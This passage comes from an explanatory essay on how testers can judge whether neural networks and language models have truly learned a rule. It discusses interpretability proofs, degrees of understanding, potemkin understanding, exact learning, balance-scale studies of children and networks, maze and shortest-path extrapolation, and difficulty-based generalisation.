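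But a network can contain an algorithm without always using it. During training, the modular-addition network had both the general method and a set of memorised answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that networks can also run several addition algorithms in parallel. Finding a general method therefore doesn't rule out a memorised exception for some rare input. Experiments are needed to show whether knowing the method helps to predict answers on untried inputs.

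Researchers can test their tools on networks whose algorithm they already know. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses transformers compiled from RASP programs, and describes a way to convert them into transformers with weights more like those of trained ones. If a method can't recover the program from such a network, researchers have little reason to trust it on others. Success is less conclusive, because an ordinary trained network may be messier than any of these test networks.

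### Proofs about every input

A proof can deal with the objection directly by accounting for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task with 16,777,216 possible inputs. They trained 151 of these transformers, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

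The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. The researchers found a shorter proof by working out how the networks operate. Each network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the numbers it attends to into its output, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

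The output depends on a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, so checking simple inputs can show how the network handles more complicated ones. Suppose the input is 10, 20, 50, 30. Suppose also that the network correctly answers 50 for every input that ends in 30, has 50 as its largest number, and contains no other number except possibly 10, and that it does the same when 20 replaces 10. Then it must answer 50 for the original input too, because mixing 10 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of them does alone. A proof based on this needs about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

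Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. One needs only about 2^21 operations, but its guarantee falls to 70.2%. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof assumes that the missing part does as much damage as possible. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee useless, but not false. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, those based on more accurate explanations generally gave stronger guarantees.

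Unlike a sample, the proof covers every extreme and border input. But a guarantee of 95.3% still allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, though the networks got only about 13,000 wrong on average. We also can't tell from the percentage whether the edge cases are among the errors.

The explanation helps testers choose which inputs to try. The networks' copying step was reliable only for numbers above about 7. This weakness should matter mainly when all four numbers are very small, and only 2,401 inputs contain nothing larger than 6. A random test of 1,000 inputs has about an 87% chance of including none of them. Someone who knew about the copying step would try an input such as 0, 1, 2, 3, but so would a tester who always starts with the smallest numbers.

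It will be difficult to prove similar results for larger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices in one part of the calculation, each error was small. But they did not know how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Their networks had only one layer, and they suspect that in deeper networks there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up from layer to layer.

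## The view that having a rule comes in degrees

Supporters of this view think a system can partly have a rule, much as a person can know some French, so a tester should measure how much of the rule it has. They can therefore accept a result like that of Gross and colleagues, whose proof covered every input but guaranteed only 95.3% accuracy.

### Degrees of understanding in philosophy

Philosophers usually treat knowing a single fact as all or nothing, but many think understanding comes in degrees. In *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), Catherine Elgin gives the example of a first-year student who has some understanding of an Athenian victory, while the student's military history professor has much more. The professor's understanding can be broader, covering more of the subject, or deeper, connecting the parts more closely. Elgin also thinks people can understand a subject partly through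 claims that are not strictly true.

Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Christoph Kelp, in *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), defines maximal understanding as complete and fully connected knowledge of a subject, and measures lesser degrees by how close they come to it. How close someone must come before we simply say that they understand depends on the context.

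Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 50, and a college uses the threshold program that has drifted to 48 to decide who passed. The program is right about 99 of the 101 possible marks. On Kelp's account, that may be close enough to estimate how many students passed, but not to decide whether a student with 49 should graduate.

### Three tiers of understanding inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply this tradition to networks. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the network connects.

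The first tier is *conceptual understanding*, in which a network connects different appearances of the same thing. The evidence is a *feature*, a direction in the network's internal activity, that responds to the thing in many forms and responds strongly to little else. Changing the feature should also change the network's behavior. One feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge.

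In the second tier, *state-of-the-world understanding*, a network connects features into facts and may update them as things change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity with near-perfect accuracy. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the network proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

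The third tier, *principled understanding*, requires a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of inputs. Researchers test for such a circuit by switching it off, or by switching off everything else, as Nanda and colleagues did with their modular-addition network.

The tiers are kinds of understanding, not degrees of it, and only the third directly concerns whether a system has a rule. Having a rule can still come in degrees because a network usually has several mechanisms working at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". They cite work on syllogisms in which a language model had a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its record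 of the board in the last few moves of a game, possibly because simpler methods were good enough by then.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the modular-addition circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, including the ability to draw conclusions about new cases. But the network can only output a number. It can't follow or give an explanation of modular addition, so it has at most some of the abilities on Hills's list.

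### Five criteria and a test for each

A tester can break the idea of partial understanding into separate criteria. The examples here use 38 + 57, which equals 95, although someone who forgets to carry will get 85.

| Criterion | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Score different parts of the domain separately | Compare sums of two-digit, ten-digit and twenty-digit numbers |
| Respect for consequences | Check whether the answers obey laws that follow from the rule | Ask for 38 + 57 and, separately, 57 + 38 |
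| Transfer to new notation | Give the same problem in an unfamiliar form | Replace each digit with a letter |
| Agreement between stating and applying | Ask for the rule, then ask for cases | Ask how carrying works, then ask for 38 + 57 |
| Detection of violations | Show correct and incorrect applications | Ask whether 38 + 57 = 85 is right |

A system can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, so its degree of understanding may be a profile rather than a single number. Not every criterion applies to every system. For example, a pocket calculator can't state the rule for addition, but nobody would consider that a fault in how it adds.

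### Swapped sums and unfamiliar symbols

Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested twelve language models on sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 2^64, which has 20 digits. The models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary sums right. Their accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers got longer.

To test respect for consequences, they compared each model's answer to *a* + *b* with its answer to *b* + *a*. Addition is *commutative*, which means the order makes no difference, but the models' two answers differed in up to 20% of cases. The tester doesn't need to know the sum, because if the answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong.

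Agreement between a + b and b + a is much weaker evidence, because quus and addition without carrying are also commutative. A tester can catch both by checking whether raising one of the numbers by one raises the answer by one. Quus gives 112 for 56 and 56 but 5 for 56 and 57. Together with the fact that adding 0 changes nothing, this law defines addition completely, but only if it holds for every pair of numbers.

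For the notation test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols, so that 7 might become Y. No model got more than 7.5% of these sums right. The rule for addition does not depend on the shapes of the digits, so this is a serious failure of transfer. But a model has to translate the symbols as well as add, and the score alone does not show which step failed. Asking the model to translate the symbols without adding them would help separate translation errors from addition errors.

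### The same procedure in words, graphs and code

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, trained models in one notation and tested them in others. Their main task is to work out how quickly someone can finish a job when some steps can happen at the same time. In one problem, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, preparing the dressing 10, and combining and serving them 5. The salad and dressing can be prepared at the same time, so the answer is 35 minutes. In general, the answer is the duration of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another.

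The researchers wrote each problem as an ordinary description, as a graph listing which steps lead to which, and as a Python function for finding the longest chain, together with its inputs. They trained models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one version of 1,364 problems and then tested them on all three versions of 225 others. They tried four training methods.

Models usually got better at the version they were trained on, but those trained on graphs or code did not reliably get better at the descriptions. One model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps. Its answer for how quickly someone could buy headphones was 44 minutes, but the right answer was 34 because two of the steps could overlap.

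A similar gap appeared in mathematics problems. After training on code, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.5% on problems written as code but only 24.0% on problems in ordinary language. The same model scored 40.5% on the ordinary-language problems when it was trained on ordinary language instead.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did much better when it trained on graphs first and descriptions second. It then solved 78.2% of the planning problems in ordinary language, compared with 69.8% after the same number of training steps on descriptions alone. It scored 43.1% when the order was reversed. Training on graphs helped the model with descriptions, but only once it had also trained on descriptions.

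The larger model GPT-4o, with no extra training, also scored 78.2%. When the researchers rewrote the problems in African American Vernacular English, keeping the steps, times and constraints the same, GPT-4o's score fell to 72.4% and the smaller model's to 57.3%. Someone who thinks having a rule comes in degrees can say that GPT-4o had more of the procedure, because its success depended less on the wording. But GPT-4o may have seen much more of the dialect in training, in which case the test partly measured familiarity with the dialect.

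Lin and colleagues also asked what predicted success on a new problem. For the model trained on graphs and then descriptions, success on descriptions correlated at 0.265 with similarity to a closely matching problem it had learned, and at 0.245 with the number of broadly similar problems. They conclude that the model transfers procedures by analogy, but both correlations are weak and the difference between them is small. A system that follows a rule should do about as well on problems unlike any it has learned, provided they are no harder. So even if Lin and colleagues are right, success that depends on a close match looks more like the generalisation by resemblance that Dasgupta and colleagues found.

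### Keystone questions and potemkins

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so teachers often treat a good definition as evidence of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues ask whether the same inference works for language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like prosperous settlements.

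They use a function to represent each way of understanding a concept. The function marks each relevant example or definition as valid or invalid. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the correct function. In learning theory, this is a specifying set for a hypothesis class made up of all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand the concept. One question may be enough, because a question about the definition of a haiku will reveal whether someone thinks its lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables.

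A model has *potemkin understanding* of a concept if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets something else about the concept wrong. This can happen because the questions were chosen to rule out the ways people misunderstand the concept, and a model may misunderstand it in other ways. Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are valid for models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways. But keystones are also valid if models have their own misunderstandings, as long as each one produces a wrong answer to some keystone question.

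The researchers tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model defined correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The average *potemkin rate* was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

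The researchers doubled the classification error rate, but not the other two rates, so that guessing, which would get half the answers wrong, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27% of the examples wrong.

One objection is that a single definition is too easy a test. When the researchers also required correct answers to several classification questions, performance on further questions improved only modestly. Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Human scores on the same questions would be stronger evidence, especially since the definition of a keystone depends on what people can get wrong.

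They also measured whether models could detect their own violations. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. The average *incoherence* score was 0.22, which is also double the actual rate, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases.

Another test used questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. In one example, the model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not grade that answer as correct.

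The average rate on this test was 0.62, which is twice the share of cases (about 31%) in which the grade was not the expected one. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound, because a model can also make a mistake and then grade it as correct. That reasoning makes the 31%, but not the doubled figure, a lower bound on the share of cases with a mistake. A disagreement may also come from a badly written question or a passing slip, so it doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the concept.

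The two self-checks rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 had the second-highest incoherence score, 0.61, but the lowest rate on the self-grading test, 0.36. o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score, 0.03, but a self-grading rate of 0.66. Both results can be accurate because the tests used different questions, but reporting only one of them as the model's ability to detect violations would be misleading.

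By the formal definition, one wrong answer is enough for potemkin understanding, so a model that makes one mistake in a thousand has it just as much as one that gets half the examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues had to measure rates to tell such models apart, so their measurements still treat potemkin understanding as a matter of degree.

### Children who can count

Children also have parts of rules. Developmental psychologists often test whether a child understands counting by asking for a certain number of objects. If the child reliably hands over the right number, including larger numbers, they conclude that the child knows that the last word in a count gives the size of the set.

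Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does Learning to Count Involve a Semantic Induction?*, tested whether 84 children who had reached this standard also understood that each number word means one more than the word before it. In this kind of test, an adult tells the child that a box contains five objects, adds one, and asks whether there are now six or seven. Many did not reliably know the answer. The children did better with small numbers such as 5 than with larger ones such as 25, even if they could count past 30. The researchers concluded that the children had first learned this about particular numbers, not as a general rule for every number they could say.

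The children could count sets correctly, and many knew what adding one did to a small number, but they could not yet apply the principle to all the numbers they could count to. This is hard to reconcile with a simple division between having a rule and not having it.

The study also bears on the idea of a keystone. Success at handing over objects looked like good evidence that a child understood how the number words work, but a child could succeed and still have a gap in that understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that the counting test was never a true keystone for this principle. That seems right, but it means that researchers have to test people to find out whether a set of questions is a keystone, because a definition may not settle the matter even when it seems to.

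### The argument for exact correctness

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) defend a much stricter standard for deductive reasoning. In arithmetic or logic, the rules fix the correct answer to every well-formed question, and one wrong step can invalidate a conclusion. They argue that developers should aim for *exact learning* (being right on every input) rather than low average error on inputs like the training data.

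Their formal measure is a system's error on the input where it does worst. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a system that always gives the same answer to the same question scores 0 if it is right everywhere and 1 otherwise. The threshold program that has drifted to 48 therefore scores 1, the same as a program that gets all 101 questions wrong.

György and colleagues use a system that compares two numbers to show how misleading an average score can be. The rules "accept if the first number is at least as large as the second" and "accept if the first number is larger" differ only when the numbers are equal. With random 50-bit numbers, that happens about once in 10^15 pairs, so a system with the wrong rule would almost certainly get a perfect score on any random test that anyone could run. Every learning method also has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of the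 two rules if it gets fewer than about 560 trillion random examples.

But if these are the only two possibilities, a tester needs just one border input, such as 7 and 7, to tell them apart. Boundary-value analysis was designed to catch this confusion between "greater than" and "at least". Well-chosen examples help a learner in the same way. György and colleagues study a learner that places its border as far as possible from the training examples. They prove that if the two numbers have 100 bits in total, this learner can learn any rule of this general type exactly from a suitable set of at most 202 examples. The set has to suit both the rule and the learner, so the same set might not work for an ordinary network.

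György and colleagues also trained a transformer on small logic problems. A typical problem gives the fact "frail" and the rule "if frail then grumpy", and asks whether "grumpy" follows. When the training data included the reasoning steps, the model scored 100% on new problems generated the same way as the training problems and 99.9% on problems generated differently. Someone who thinks having a rule comes in degrees would call this excellent transfer. György and colleagues call it near-perfect but point out that the model still hasn't achieved exact learning.

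### How each side answers the other

Someone who thinks that having a rule comes in degrees can object that a worst-case score is too crude to guide anyone. If a developer reduces the number of inputs a system gets wrong from a million to one, the system has improved greatly, but its score stays at 1. The score would also imply that any adult who has ever made a mistake in a long calculation lacks the rule for addition.

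György and colleagues propose a goal for developers, not a definition of having a rule, so they don't have to deny that people can add. They can also say that human fallibility is a poor standard for machines, since formal systems already reason without errors. As societies give AI systems more power to act, even a rare mistake could be unacceptable if it had catastrophic consequences.

Their objection to averages is harder to answer. A figure such as 99.9% depends on how often each kind of input comes up, and the developer of a general-purpose system does not know what users will ask. A system that confuses "at least" with "greater than" is almost perfect on random pairs of numbers but wrong every time in a program that compares only equal numbers. Nobody can therefore say how much of the rule the system has without first choosing how to weight the inputs. Someone who thinks having a rule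 comes in degrees can respond by reporting separate scores for separate kinds of input, as the five criteria already require, but the tester still has to think of the right kinds.

György and colleagues acknowledge that exactness has its own practical problem, since verifying it by testing alone might require trying all 2^100 pairs of 50-bit numbers. They answer that a goal can be worth pursuing even when nobody can confirm that a particular system has reached it. This is a reasonable reply for someone designing a training method, but it doesn't tell a tester what to conclude about a system that has passed every test so far.

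Exact correctness also doesn't show how a system gets its answers. The lookup table for the threshold task is exact, but nothing connects its entries, so on Beckmann and Queloz's account it has no principled understanding.

A tester can combine the two standards by asking on which inputs a system is exactly right. For example, checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 can establish that a system adds perfectly in that range, even if it fails on larger numbers. Systems can differ by degree in how large this range is, but each must be right on every input within it. This approach works best when someone can describe where the errors are. If users know that the drifted threshold program is wrong only on 48 and 49, they can check those two marks by hand. If they knew only that a program was wrong on two of the 101 marks, they would have to check all 101.

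## Whether success on extreme inputs carries over to ordinary ones

Testers sometimes try a system only on its largest, longest or most difficult inputs and assume it will handle ordinary ones. Teachers often reason the same way when they see a student solve the hardest problem on a sheet and don't check the easy ones. This is reasonable when the hard problem includes the easy ones, as when a long multiplication problem requires the times tables.

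A system without the general rule could still pass a test on extreme inputs. Inputs that people find hard may be easy for a machine. The training data may have included the extreme inputs or very similar ones. The extreme inputs may also lie so far from the border that a much cruder rule gets them right. These explanations predict different failures on ordinary inputs.

### Multiplying and adding on a balance scale

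Psychologists have studied the effect of distance from the border for decades, using a task that Robert Siegler adapted in 1976 to find out which rules children follow. A beam rests on a central support, with evenly spaced pegs along each side. The experimenter puts identical weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level. The beam tips toward the side with more *torque*, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the support. A simpler rival rule adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them.

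A child who predicts which way a balance beam will tip by adding weight and distance, instead of multiplying them, can be right on extreme problems and wrong on ordinary ones. With 5 weights at distance 4 on the left and 2 weights at distance 1 on the right, the torques are 20 and 2 and the sums are 9 and 3, so both methods give the right answer, left. With 1 weight at distance 6 on the left and 3 weights at distance 3 on the right, the torques are 6 and 9, so the beam tips right. But the sums are 7 and 6, so a child who adds will say left.

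Problems of this second kind are rare. Dandurand and Shultz (2009), in *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, consider a scale with up to five weights and five pegs on each side, which gives 625 problems. In 200 of them the cues conflict, because one side has more weights and the other has its weights farther from the center. Adding gives the wrong answer to only 52 of the 625 problems, all of them among these 200, so a child who adds will score 92% on the full set.

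All 52 mistakes are close to the border, where the two torques are equal. Adding always gives the right answer when the torques differ by 5 or more, as they do in 362 of the 625 problems. A tester who used only those 362 problems, which include the most lopsided ones, could not tell whether a child multiplies or adds.

Siegler chose types of problem on which different strategies lead to different scores. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) lists the expected percentage of correct answers for five strategies, including adding. Someone who guesses among the three possible answers should get 33% right.

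| Problem | Look only at weights | Use distance only if weights are equal | Guess if the cues conflict | Add if the cues conflict | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, different distances | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cues conflict, more weights wins, adding works | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Cues conflict, more weights wins, adding fails | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Cues conflict, greater distance wins, adding works | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
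| Cues conflict, greater distance wins, adding fails | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |

A child who looks only at the weights correctly answers every conflict problem in which the side with more weights goes down, but fails the simpler problems in which only the distances differ. When the child starts considering distance, the score on those conflict problems should fall from 100% to 33%, even though the child now understands more. A high score on problems that look difficult can therefore come from the least advanced strategy in the table.

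### Children do better when the difference is large

Ferretti and Butterfield reported in 1986 that children are more often right when the two torques are further apart, which psychologists call the *torque-difference effect*. A child can therefore appear to use a more advanced strategy simply because the experimenter chose problems with large differences.

Psychologists disagree about what the effect shows. If children follow one of Siegler's strategies, the size of the difference should not matter among problems of the same type, but if they form an overall impression from both cues, problems with larger differences should be easier. Later researchers reanalysed the 1986 data and found the effect only where the differences were extreme, so supporters of fixed strategies concluded that their account still held. Even so, someone who tests children with extreme problems would overestimate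 their ability.

The effect can also come from a fixed strategy if the experimenter mixes problem types. A child who always adds will solve every conflict problem with a large difference but miss some with a small one. To distinguish this child from one who judges by impression, the experimenter has to separate the problems that adding solves from those it doesn't.

Hofman and colleagues compared the two accounts on two groups of children. In the first group, 779 children took a written test, and a model with fixed strategies fitted their answers best. It sorted the children into nine groups, six of which matched recognisable strategies, such as saying that the side with the *smaller* distance would go down. The other 808 children played an online game with a 20-second time limit, feedback and rewards. For them, the best-fitting model let accuracy vary with the torque difference, and none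 of its four groups clearly matched a strategy that earlier researchers had found. The online players were younger on average and most had practised a great deal, so we can't tell whether the time limit, the practice or something else caused the difference. But the results suggest that neither account fits all children.

Shultz and Schmidt (1991), in *A Cascade-Correlation model of balance scale phenomena*, also found a torque-difference effect in small neural networks trained on balance problems, along with an orderly series of stages like Siegler's. Sudden changes of strategy don't settle whether a system has the general rule either. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland describe a network that at first uses only the weights on the scale and later uses distance when the weights are equal. This change shows the same statistical signs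 of a sudden jump that researchers had found in children.

### Whether a network learned to multiply

Quinlan and colleagues argued in 2007 that a network of this kind had not learned the torque rule and that it followed rules children do not. In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) responded mainly to the second claim. They said the statistical method behind it tends to find small groups that are unreliable and hard to interpret.

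Dandurand and Shultz addressed the complaint about torque. They trained 20 networks on randomly chosen problems. Most of the problems had equal distances on both sides, because the researchers assumed that children rarely encounter devices on which distance varies. The networks did well on a standard set of 24 problems and on the 148 conflict problems that can be solved by adding, but badly on conflict problems that require multiplication. By the usual criterion of 80% correct, a network like this could count as having reached Siegler's final stage.

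The researchers then added a second network to each system. They gave it a ready-made function that computes the difference between the torques, and trained it on 25 of the 52 problems for which adding gives the wrong answer. The combined systems solved over 90% of the remaining 27. Dandurand and Shultz conclude that networks can learn to follow a genuine torque rule, and they compare the ready-made function to a science lesson.

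This shows that a network can learn to use a multiplication rule it is given, but not that it can discover the rule. The systems also had help from a third network, which determined when to use the original network's answer. One of its inputs was the size of the torque difference, which directly measures how close a problem is to the border. Earlier work by Shultz and colleagues suggests that networks can learn the rule from examples alone if the examples include enough problems where adding gives the wrong answer, although those networks did not go through the earlier stages seen in children. The networks' success depended on training near the border, and a tester could not tell from their scores on easier problems whether they had received it.

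### Larger mazes and different mazes

More recent experiments with mazes show that a system can succeed on inputs far larger than any in its training data and still fail on small ones. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) tested two networks that other researchers had trained on 9-by-9 mazes. The training mazes had no loops and only one way out of the starting point. Both networks repeat the same calculation, so they can spend longer on harder mazes.

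One network, DT-Net, solved all 100 test mazes at each of ten sizes, up to 99 by 99, when given 3,000 repetitions. The other, PI-Net, was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes but solved fewer mazes above 59 by 59. Someone who saw only DT-Net's results would naturally have concluded that it had learned how to solve mazes.

The researchers then tested mazes whose starting point had more than one way out. DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell to 94%. Accuracy decreased as the number of ways out increased. It also dropped steeply in mazes with loops, where extra repetitions did not help.

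DT-Net's failures on loops suggest that its method resembles *dead-end filling*, a simple way to solve a maze. Dead-end filling blocks off every dead end, then any new dead ends this creates, and so on until only the path from start to finish is left. Loops never become dead ends, so they stay in the answer. DT-Net left them in too. On 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

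Size was a poor test because a larger maze only needs more rounds of dead-end filling, each the same as before. The 99 by 99 mazes were good evidence that DT-Net could keep repeating its method without going wrong, but they could not show whether the method worked on mazes with loops. Dead-end filling would also solve mazes whose starting point has several ways out, but DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of those at the smallest size. It had therefore learned only an approximation to dead-end filling, which its perfect score on huge mazes did not reveal.

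Knutson and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training new networks on data that included some mazes with loops, which the original training data lacked. Even a very small number of loops greatly improved overall accuracy. But the new networks were worse at extending to larger mazes, and they were harder to predict because the researchers could not identify any algorithm that they followed.

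The difficulty of a maze may depend on the length of the route rather than the size of the maze. Researchers have asked *video models*, which produce a film from a prompt, to show a route through a maze. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) describes a method for picking promising attempts by such models. On mazes of the same size, the method succeeded 62.2% of the time when the goal was in a random place but only 7.5% when it was in the far corner. The length of the route explained the gap. The models reliably managed routes of up to nine steps, even on large grids, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on routes of 13 steps or more. Someone who tested them on large mazes with nearby goals would wrongly conclude that they could handle the extremes, because the routes in those tests would be short.

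### New maps and longer paths

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, separated the effects of an unfamiliar map from those of a longer route. They trained small transformers to give the shortest path between two points on a grid with some of its connections blocked. The models had to write out the moves (north, south, east or west) without any working. In training, the models first saw random walks on every map, including those later used for testing, so they could learn which points were connected. But they saw examples of shortest paths from only one map.

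On the other maps, the models found a shortest path more than 90% of the time when the path was no longer than those in training. This is good evidence that they had learned more than a list of routes. On longer paths, accuracy fell sharply, even on the map they had trained on. They solved 77% of paths with 21 to 30 steps and 53% of those with 31 to 40.

The researchers checked whether longer paths failed because they gave the models more chances to meet a stretch they couldn't handle. They cut each path into two halves, each within the training range for length, and tested the halves separately. For paths of 31 to 40 steps, the models got both halves right 80% of the time. In those cases, they got the whole path right only 59% of the time. Most of the failures therefore came from producing the long path as a whole. Letting a model make ten attempts and keeping the shortest raised its accuracy,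 but accuracy still fell as paths got longer.

When Tong and colleagues added paths of 32 and 34 steps, amounting to about 1% of the training data, accuracy on paths of 30 steps rose to nearly 90%. Adding shorter paths of 22 and 24 steps made little difference, even when they made up 12% of the data.

When the model gets paths of 30 steps right, it has only filled a gap next to lengths it had already seen. A tester who didn't know about the added examples might wrongly conclude that the model had extended its rule beyond its training, because most of the training paths are much shorter than 30 steps. Success on an extreme input is weaker evidence for the rule if the training data included similar extremes, and a tiny number of them can be enough to weaken it. Training on extremes also doesn't always help elsewhere. When the researchers added paths of 80 steps instead, accuracy on paths of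 30 steps got worse.

Under some conditions, success on a few examples does carry over to other inputs. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied networks whose structure follows the connections of a map. They proved that if such a network performs as well as possible on a small set of shortest-path problems, with as few non-zero weights as possible, it must carry out steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly updates each point's distance from the start, using its neighbours' distances and the lengths of the connections to them. A network that comes close to this optimum will compute nearly correct distances on any map, for paths of up to a fixed number of steps.

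The set of examples works here because the design of the network and the penalty on its weights rule out other ways of fitting them. Passing the same examples would not guarantee that a transformer had learned the general rule. Tong and colleagues' models were also small and gave their answers without intermediate steps, so the results don't show how a large model that reasons step by step would do on long paths.

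### Questions that are hard for people and easy for machines

So far, "extreme" has meant something measurable, such as a large difference, a big maze or a long path. For mathematics or science questions, testers usually rely on human judgement, such as the school year in which students learn the material. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared several such measures with the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions.

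A method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). A model has a 50% chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance of solving one that is two units easier.

The human measures were a poor guide to the difficulty that the researchers calculated from the models' results. The highest rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics questions. In a set of difficult questions from many subjects, the correlation for answer length was −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for the models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in grade-school mathematics, but −0.08 in competition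 mathematics.

It would not be unusual for a model to pass some questions that seem hard to people and fail some that seem easy. This doesn't prove that people and machines find different things hard, because grade levels and answer lengths are only rough measures of human difficulty. Kordi and colleagues note that these human measures do not consistently agree with one another. A direct comparison between people and machines would require data on how often people get each question wrong.

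The puzzling pattern should become rarer when questions are ranked by how hard they are for machines. Kordi and colleagues divided each set of questions into ten groups by calculated difficulty and tested a family of newer models on them, whose results they had not used in the calculation. These models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. On average, then, a model that did well on questions that were hard for machines did even better on the easier ones, though individual questions can still go against the trend.

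When questions are ranked by how well models answer them, a difficult question will be rated as easy if many models have memorised its answer. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the questions in training. A low difficulty score can therefore mean either that a question needs little reasoning or that models already know the answer, and their results on a new question of the same kind would be very different in the two cases.

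### Training on hard questions is a different matter

Kordi and colleagues' main experiment was about training rather than testing. They trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from one difficulty group at a time and measured how much they improved on the others. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they trained on. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models did worse than before training. On one set of reasoning tasks, for example, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones.

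The experiment shows that improvement on hard questions is a poor sign of improvement on easy ones. The researchers draw a broader conclusion, that we can't assume a model that does well on hard problems will also do well on easy ones. The experiment gives this some support, since training on hard questions can damage a model's performance elsewhere. But a model can gain nothing on easy questions because it was already good at them, and even after a drop it may still do better on them than on the hard ones. The results also don't show how often the leading models of 2026, which are more capable than the ones in this experiment, solve hard problems and fail easy ones.

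The result also depends on the training method. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to reproduce given answers, whereas Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it at every token. They compared training on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher always solved, 25,000 that it never solved, and a random selection. The students reached nearly the same final accuracy in all three cases. Even training on grade-school problems produced more than 80% of the usual improvement on tests that included competition mathematics.

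Li and colleagues think the students learn how the teacher reasons rather than its answers to particular problems. If so, what a student learns from an easy problem can help it solve a hard one. Their tests covered mostly hard problems, so the results are better evidence for transfer from easy problems to hard ones than from hard to easy.

### Telling the explanations apart

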